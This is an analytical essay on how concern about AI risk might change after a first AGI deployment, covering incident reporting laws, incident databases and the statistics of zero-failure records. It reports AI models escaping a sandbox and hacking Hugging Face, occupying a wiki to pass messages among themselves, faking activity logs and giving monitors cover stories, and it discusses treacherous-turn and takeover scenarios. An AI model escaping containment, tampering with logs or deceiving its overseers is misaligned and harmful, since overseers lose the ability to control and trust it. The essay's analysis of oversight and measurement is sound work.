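# How public and expert concern about AI risk would change after a first deployment of advanced AI

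## What counts as a first deployment and as concern

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Its first deployment is the first time someone uses such a system for real work. Arguments about the dangers of AGI have so far rested on theory and on the behaviour of weaker systems. Once an AGI is in use, people will also have a record of what it did. It is unclear whether that record would raise or lower concern among the public and AI researchers, and the answer depends partly on what "deployment" and "concern" mean.

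Deployment might reassure people as they use AI, or alarm them as it grows more powerful. Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, argues that tangible benefits, rather than a publicity campaign, could win over the American public. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects AI to rise quickly up the political agenda once human-level systems are in wide use.

### Why no single date will mark it

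Definitions of AGI disagree about what to measure. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) sets a stricter bar for human-level AI, which must do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human does. Other definitions leave the economy out. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore thinks AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, denies that today's systems are general at all, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not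 need the whole internet to learn.

Definitions do little to settle whether a particular system counts as AGI, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists.

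Astra's results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to real office work. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test set-up and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that kept the model's reasoning between requests. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on why people still hesitate to call the model AGI, reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%.

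AGI already exists under the loosest definitions and is some way off under the strictest. Astra looks borderline if AGI means doing most intellectual work at the level of a skilled person. It is far better than most skilled people at mathematics but still unreliable at the long, loosely specified tasks that make up an office worker's day.

Brockman does not commit to a date either. 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, summarises an interview in which he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. 吴 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to identify the turning point, even afterwards. Contracts and regulators will not settle the date. The term "AGI" was once a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft but no longer is, according to Siegler (2026)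 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Review of new models before release is voluntary in the United States, and Europe has no pre-release check, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

Even a system that everyone agreed to call AGI would have several events that could count as its first deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or instead of release. External deployment also happens in steps. For example, OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, but kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

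*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies already hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If an AGI were first deployed only internally, staff could gather evidence about it long before anyone else, and the public would know only what the company disclosed or employees leaked. The model could still affect people outside the company. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

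### What could follow a first deployment

A first deployment can change minds only if people survive it and have time to observe it. They may well do both, because doing a skilled person's work takes much less capability than defeating everyone who would try to switch the system off. Thomas Kwa made a similar point in a comment on *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022), a questionnaire posted on a forum for people interested in AI risk. Kwa gave a more than 80% chance that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of its makers) would disempower humanity. But Kwa thought the first AGI in use would probably fall short of that capability unless progress was extremely fast, and that more dangerous systems would follow days to years later.

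A gap of days leaves almost no time for the accidents, inquiries and elections that could happen over a gap of years. Uneven ability also complicates the order of events, because a system can be dangerous in one field before it is competent in the rest. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. It means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

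The period after a first deployment could take four forms:

- Quiet. The system does its work, it is in fact safe, and nothing serious goes wrong.
- Marked by small visible failures. An AI left to run a shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and granting leave to anyone who asked, as 虎嗅网 recounts.
- Dangerous but outwardly quiet. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Barak discusses, a badly misaligned system called Agent 4 helps to build its successor and deceptively makes it worse. A system that behaved well only while it was weak (the "treacherous turn") would produce the same calm.
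- Ended early by catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that escapes and releases a virus, so that people desperate for a cure hand it computing power. Opinion has little time to move in this case.

A period without visible problems looks the same from outside, at least for a while, whether the AI is safe or dangerous. Barak expects that people would get some warning. Barak thinks that models in 2026 may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but do not pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than the virus story because it requires no sudden jump in ability, and thinks signs of trouble should appear along the way. Barak also guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess" of many harms with no single cause. People would then see many small failures but could disagree for years about whether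 they amounted to a larger problem.

Froolow's survey splits the path to catastrophe into six conditional steps, none of which concerns how an estimate would change after an AGI had been at work for a time. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, reports the answers of 42 respondents, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. On average, respondents put the probability at 72.8% that aligned AI will at first be much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy. For a later step, they put it at 57.0% that a misaligned AGI which gets hold of real power will go on to disempower roughly everyone. The probabilities for all six steps multiply to 18.7%.

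For these respondents, seeing whether people can contain a misbehaving AI would probably settle more than seeing whether AI misbehaves. The experts and the full group differ most on the disempowerment step, where the experts averaged 75.9% and the full group 57.0%. Using the full group's figure for that step lowers the experts' product from 29.6% to about 22%, roughly two thirds of the way to the full group's 18.7%. The sample is small and comes from a community that already cared about the subject, so these results are weak evidence about anyone else.

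### Four things that go by the name of concern

People use "concern" to mean general unease about AI, an estimated probability of catastrophe, salience (how high the issue ranks among the things a person cares about), or support for restrictions such as a pause or a ban. These four often change together, but one can change without the others.

A bookkeeper whose firm brings in an AI agent might feel less uneasy about AI after watching it reconcile accounts for six months. If two of her colleagues lost their jobs in that time, AI might also become the issue she votes on, and she might want the government to limit its use in offices. If a pollster asked her for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, she might still say 5%, as she did the year before, because nothing she has seen at work bears on it. Her unease would have fallen, the salience of AI and her support for restrictions would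 have risen, and her probability estimate would be unchanged, so a journalist could accurately describe her as either reassured or alarmed.

Insiders are divided in a similar way. Many of the employees in Mills's report believe that the strongest internal models are not safe to release, but some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

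Even the probability, which looks like the firmest of the four, depends on how one combines people's answers. In Bates's survey, the choice of method changes the community's estimate more than tenfold without anyone changing their mind. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%. Bates also ran 5,000 simulations, each drawing one respondent's answer at random for every step, and the geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%.

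Barak's and Leicht's expectations conflict less than they appear to, because they are about different measures of concern. Barak is writing about how warmly people regard AI and Leicht about how much political attention it gets, so they could both turn out to be right.

### Whether attitudes to present AI carry over

Polls can only record what people think of the AI they know or imagine. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, argues that these answers are a poor guide to how people would react to AGI, because people are bad at imagining hypothetical situations and instead judge the systems in front of them. Those systems were clever but hard to feel threatened by, because they could barely affect the world, did not think when nobody was using them, and had no lasting goals.

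The author expects the visible arrival of AGI to change the probability that experts assign to extinction and the salience of the risk to the public. In the author's view, most experts who dismiss extinction risk do so because they don't believe full AGI is coming soon, and its arrival would remove that reason for doubt. People outside the field tend to picture the AI of science fiction, which has goals and agency, and already think that building it sounds dangerous. AGI's arrival would make them feel more urgency without changing their beliefs.

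The essay uses COVID-19 as its model for how quickly concern could spread. A few people became very worried and forcefully told others to worry too, and average attitudes changed within weeks. The same could happen if only a minority found an AGI disturbing. The essay presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and treats present attitudes as some evidence of future ones, though not much. The discussion under the essay raises a precedent that points the other way. Public belief in climate change fell while the evidence for it grew, because the subject had become partisan.

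Now that models act as agents, the properties whose absence supported the argument have begun to appear, though unevenly. Agency is the clearest case, since Astra works directly inside other software and the models that broke into Hugging Face plainly affected the world. Persistence has arrived in part. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra works alone for days on jobs that span several occupations, but also that it discards the notations it invents and does not build on them in later tasks. Lasting goals are more doubtful. Barak sees no sign that models covertly pursue goals of their own. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story, which is worrying, but a model can conceal a shortcut without having any long-term aim.

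If the argument is right, some of the shift should already be visible. Fried reports that worries about the pace of AI have grown louder since the Hugging Face disclosure, and the employees who spoke to Mills are clearly alarmed. Both reports fit the argument, but they cover people close to the industry or to public debate about it, and neither describes a change in mass opinion like the one in early 2020. We would need to look at polls to find a change of that kind.

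The comparison with COVID is also the weakest part of the essay. The pandemic came with a daily count of deaths and reached nearly everyone at once, whereas offices adopt AI agents one at a time. If Karpathy is right about the smooth curve, there will be no particular week when people first see "actual AGI", and they may get used to AI agency gradually. This is a stronger argument against a sudden change than against the claim that old attitudes are a poor guide.

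That claim applies to worry as well as complacency, though the author draws only the alarming conclusion. Much of the worry about present AI concerns deepfakes, bias and other harms in the news, and it may not carry over to AGI either. Someone whose main complaint is deepfakes might become less worried after encountering a competent, well-behaved AGI.

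## What can be observed after a deployment

How much AGI changes people's minds will depend on what they see of it. Most people will directly observe only the systems they use, and will learn about the rest from regulators, journalists, developers, government testers and statistics that agencies collect for other purposes. These sources already exist for today's AI, and the incidents of 2026 give some idea of how well they work. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own.

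### Duties to report

Legally required reports ought to be the most dependable source of information, since they do not depend on companies volunteering it or journalists looking for it. The European Union and California already require such reports for the most advanced models. New York's requirement begins on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

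Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

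The Act does not set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The limit is five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

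The German wiki incident did not fit these categories. OpenAI's agents occupied the wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code sets no deadline for such an event.

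Another gap in the Act concerns models that a company never releases. Article 55 applies once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, but it still reported the break-in to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) thinks the Act did cover this case but warns that it may not cover future ones.

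Outsiders cannot be sure which incidents OpenAI has reported to the European Commission. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed a filing about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face but not about the wiki. According to Euractiv, OpenAI also filed no report on RubyGems, a public software registry where independent researchers say its agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the same spokesperson mentions only "an incident report from OpenAI", which is consistent with either account. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is the latest and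 distinguishes between the incidents, but readers have no filing to check it against.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the dilemma behind it, which is that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Under the law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

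Few events qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, count four kinds of critical incident, three of which require actual harm. The harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind requires no injury, but three conditions have to hold together:

- The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.
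- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to an exclusion for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They think greater catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to prove. They also object to the rule's design because a company has to understand an incident quite well before it can tell whether the law applies, even though reports are meant to help people understand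 incidents.

The Office answers that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That fairly describes a law about catastrophes, but the law leaves out most near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), which make up much of the evidence that could arrive before a catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026).

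The public would learn little even from a reported incident. Under the law, as published by Counsel Stack, the developer gives the state the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The state does not have to make this public. It will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An incident from early 2026 could therefore take a year to become public, and then only as part of a total. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

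New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same words but allows only 72 hours to report one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports should therefore come sooner but cover the same narrow set of events.

Mandatory reporting of more ordinary harms will start later. The EU plans a separate duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report deaths and other serious harm to national authorities. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

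### Incident databases

Public databases take in far more than regulators do, because a news story is enough to create an entry. One such database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI plausibly could have led to harm) and events that are neither. If articles about one event receive different labels, the event gets the most common one, so the way reporters frame a story can determine whether it counts as harm.

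The OECD monitor is open to anyone and runs every day on events from the previous one to four days. But it covers only what news outlets report, and the OECD does not verify the stories. Its total is also uncertain, because the methodology gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes two schemes for classifying its entries. The first records the type of harm and whether it has occurred or may follow; 214 incidents had these labels at the time. The second covers why a system failed. It encourages editors to consider likely causes as well as known ones, because outsiders can often learn from the news what went wrong but not why.

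Three of the OECD's entries show how hard it is to count incidents:

- 21 July 2026: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* describes a break-in at one company, with no theft of customer data.
- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* covers the same break-in but adds four more platforms and "data exfiltration".
- 23 August: *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* combines it with cases at Meta and Anthropic and an investigation by the state of Alabama.

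Counting entries would give three incidents. That overcounts the Hugging Face break-in, which appears in all three entries, and undercounts the cases of three companies, which the August entry combines. The category of harm also changes, from disruption of critical infrastructure in the July 21 entry to harm to property in the August one.

The OECD's procedure makes such overlaps likely. The monitor adds articles to an existing event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. Software compares each new entry with the ten most similar old ones, but it did not merge these three. The monitor is therefore most likely to duplicate the stories that journalists follow for weeks, which tend to be the important ones.

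### Why a count is not a rate

Removing the duplicates would not turn the count into a measure of risk. The number of entries in a database is roughly a product of four things:

entries = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share that people notice and report × entries per reported incident

Only the number of incidents per unit of use measures how safe the system is. Suppose that in a year use triples, incidents per task fall by half, and press interest and a new reporting law together double the share of incidents that people report. An incident database would then receive three times as many reports a year (3 × ½ × 2), even though the system had become safer.

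Press attention also changes for reasons unrelated to the risk. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A declining theme may reflect less harm or less interest from editors. New laws also change official counts. Reports under New York's law start at zero in January 2027, so they can only rise from there, whatever happens to the risk.

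A rate needs a denominator, as in accidents per million flights. For AI, the obvious options are users, tasks or hours of work. The choice matters because an agent that works alone for twelve hours has far more opportunity to cause trouble than a chatbot answering one question, yet each could count as a single use. Outsiders seldom have any of these numbers for a particular model.

A lower incident rate does not always mean less harm. In the example above, the number of tasks tripled while the rate per task halved, so the true number of incidents rose by half. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI with a job should care about the rate, but a government worried about total damage should care about the number of incidents. The public could therefore become more worried and the engineers less worried without either group making a mistake.

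### What companies publish

Developers hold most of the evidence about a deployment, including how much people use their models. Their most familiar publication is the system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities and safety tests. California now requires a similar report before release, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Because a system card comes out with the model, it mostly contains evidence from before deployment. Readers learn how the model behaved in use only if the company reports on it later.

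Companies also promise assessments of particular risks, but outsiders have little control over whether they are published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to the complaint, the promised assessments included one for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

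Studies of usage data could estimate what share of all use is harmful. A developer can take a random sample of sessions and use a classifier to flag the harmful ones. If the classifier flagged 50 sessions in a sample of one million, the developer could estimate about 5,000 in every 100 million. Such a study can also detect patterns that no user would report, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. However, it finds only what the classifier looks for, and it cannot show what a user does with a fraudulent letter after copying it. It also leaves out open models that people run on their own machines, which send no logs to anyone.

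The EU AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

Disclosures of incidents can come late. The agents occupied the German wiki in the spring, outside researchers found the traces, and OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks by then. Later that month, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases of models acting in unintended ways, according to Euractiv.

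Outside investigators can improve on a company's own account, within limits the company sets. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face case. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The two organisations also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

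These omissions matter because the same incident can support different conclusions. Arnold and Llerena, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, ask how strong the sandbox was, whether the prompts pushed the models towards extreme measures, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there were warning signs in earlier incidents. An escape from a weak sandbox would mostly show careless engineering, while an unprompted escape from a strong one would be better evidence that more capable models will be hard to contain. A one-page summary may not give readers enough detail to tell which kind of escape occurred.

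Arnold and Llerena note that a company that voluntarily shares information exposes itself to more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A ranking of developers by published incidents would partly reflect how willing each developer was to disclose them.

### Tests by governments

Government testers can publish findings before any harm occurs and without a company's permission. In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to evaluate models and request access to them, but the unit responsible has only 36 people, according to The Next Web. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Office's safety unit.

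Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce, but it has recruited technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the same statement. Arnold and Llerena call its research on model capabilities crucial and recommend it to American policymakers as a source of expertise. A tester like this chooses its own questions, so it can produce a record even if nothing has gone wrong. It still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and the public sees its results only if it publishes them.

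Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability before it harms anyone. They don't show how many people will try to use that ability, or how often a model will misbehave during ordinary work. Tests of behaviour can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Traces in ordinary statistics

Some evidence will come from records unrelated to AI. For example, California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but no comparable rule requires AI developers to tell the public if a model escapes.

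Breach reports avoid some of the problems of AI incident counts. Analysts can compare them with earlier years, and an organisation can report a breach without knowing whether AI was involved. But because the reports may not identify AI's role, analysts cannot tell from the total how much of an increase AI caused. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could also cause a sudden cluster of breaches.

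Attackers also do not need the newest model. The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI systems. He sees the threat in open models, many of them Chinese, that are only months behind the best closed ones. He also argues that defenders will need superior models, which OpenAI sells, so his company has a commercial interest in this forecast.

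If attacks rose soon after a new model came out, the attackers might still be using something else. Other models will keep improving and spreading after a first deployment of AGI, so anyone who simply compared attacks before and after would attribute those models' effects to the AGI.

Cyberattack figures mostly count misuse by people, but they could also include a loss of control that nobody has recognised. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source until 21 July. In a breach register, the case would have looked like any other hack until then, and might have continued to if OpenAI had not found the link or had not disclosed it.

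Slow social harm is harder still to detect, because it builds up over years without an event that anyone could report. If a bookkeeper leaves and her firm gives her work to an AI agent instead of hiring a replacement, there is no incident to enter in a database. The change will eventually show up in employment figures, but statisticians may need years to separate it from the effects of interest rates, trade and everything else that influences hiring.

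### What internal deployment hides

Outsiders would have the least evidence if a developer first deployed an AGI internally. There would be no customers to complain, no public system for independent researchers to test and perhaps no system card. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and expect internal models to be more capable than public ones and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards.

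California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They are confidential, and they exist only if the company has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty, without minimum standards, gives companies an incentive to assess less.

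Outsiders can see only the activity that reaches systems outside the company. Hugging Face noticed an intruder on its servers, and independent researchers found the agents' activity on the wiki and at RubyGems. An internal model that sabotaged an experiment or misled its overseers without touching an outside system would leave no such trace. Even the company's staff might have an incomplete record, since Mission Local reports that METR found the agents in the Hugging Face case had faked parts of their activity logs.

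A developer's silence about containment failures is weak evidence of safety. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and warned that other companies might have had similar ones. Meta disclosed its own within weeks.

Employees could read the logs, repeat a worrying episode under controlled conditions and compare the number of failures with the amount of work done. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a worried employee knew something new or had always been worried.

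### Where each kind of harm would show first

The table lists four kinds of harm and the evidence of each that is likely to appear first. An accident here is harm that an AI causes by failing at its assigned work while people can still correct or stop it.

| Kind of harm | Likely first signals | Who sees them first | What is easily missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Government tests that reveal a dangerous ability; suspicious accounts in usage data; a jump in breach or fraud reports | Testers, developers, victims and security agencies | AI's share of the increase; open models on private machines |
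| Accident | Complaints, lawsuits and news stories, which then enter incident databases | Users and journalists | Failures that nobody notices or that companies settle privately; the amount of use |
| Loss of control | Odd activity in a developer's logs; intrusions with no obvious human attacker | The developer's staff, or the owners of affected systems | Anything that stays inside the company; records that the AI has altered |
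| Slow social harm | Changing patterns in usage data; later, employment and health statistics and repeated surveys | Developers, then statisticians and researchers | Gradual change with no single event; what would have happened without AI |

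## How far a year without disaster should lower the estimated risk

If none of these sources reports a serious incident in the year after a first deployment, that record is evidence of safety. The evidence is stronger the more use the record covers and the more probable an incident would have been if the system were dangerous. Surgeons, aircraft engineers and developers of driverless cars have long had to estimate the risk of failures they have not yet seen, and their methods apply to AI with some changes.

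### The rule of three

Take a system that fails at each task with probability p, where the outcome of one task has no effect on any other. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

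p ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication cannot rule out a 3% risk of it.

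For an AI system that has completed 10 million tasks without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10 million. If people give the system a billion tasks a day, that bound still allows 300 failures a day.

Heavy use also builds up a record quickly. At a billion tasks a day, the system completes 10 million in about 14 minutes. A clean year would cover 365 billion tasks and lower the bound to about 8 failures per trillion tasks. If use stayed the same, the bound for the following year would be three failures, whether the system was used heavily or rarely, because the forecast would cover as many tasks as the record. How much three failures a year would matter depends on the harm each could do, which might range from a spoiled spreadsheet to thousands of deaths.

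The bound is a pessimistic limit, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. For instance, multiplying the 95% bounds for two independent safeguards would give a figure much more cautious than a 95% bound on the chance that both fail.

### How much testing reliability takes

Driverless cars show that a respectable safety record can prove little. Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, found no reported injuries in a million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the injury rate at 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. The rate for American drivers is 77 per 100 million, according to *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation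 RAND. Waymo's record therefore could not rule out that its cars were almost four times as dangerous as human drivers. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 46% chance of driving a million miles without a reported injury.

Deaths are rarer, so their rate takes longer to test. Americans die on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and it would take longer if the cars were safer because deaths would be less frequent.

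Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Repairing faults during testing does not help enough. For one small program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

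Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by working out what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s hours. After one year without failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting a second. Likewise, an observer can give it a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours only after seeing it run for a billion hours without failing.

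Most people start with some opinion about how reliable a system is. But Littlewood and Strigini show that very high confidence after a short test comes almost entirely from that prior opinion. An observer who sees a program run for a thousand hours without failure and concludes that it will probably run for a million must have more or less believed that beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message about the limits of testing was still valid after two decades. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, so the doubt had shifted from the amount of testing to whether the test set-up could be trusted. They also said that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, contrary to what later writers had assumed, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

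### Updating between two hypotheses

A bound does not tell anyone what to believe, because that also depends on what they knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious 95% bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Being candid here means stating a prior, the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and then updating it with Bayes' rule:

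P(dangerous | evidence) = P(evidence | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(evidence)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a newly deployed AGI is dangerous. She puts the chance of a visible incident in its first year at 50% if it is dangerous and 10% if it is safe, since even a safe system might have an accident that looks alarming. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

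Out of 1,000 systems that fit her beliefs, 200 would be dangerous and 800 would be safe. During the year, 100 of the dangerous systems and 80 of the safe ones would cause an incident, leaving 100 dangerous and 720 safe systems without one.

- After a quiet year, the probability of danger is 100 out of 820, or 12.2%.
- After an incident, it is 100 out of 180, or 55.6%.

The two changes differ so much in size because their likelihood ratios differ. A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under its rival. An incident is five times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe (50% against 10%), while a quiet year is only 1.8 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is dangerous (90% against 50%).

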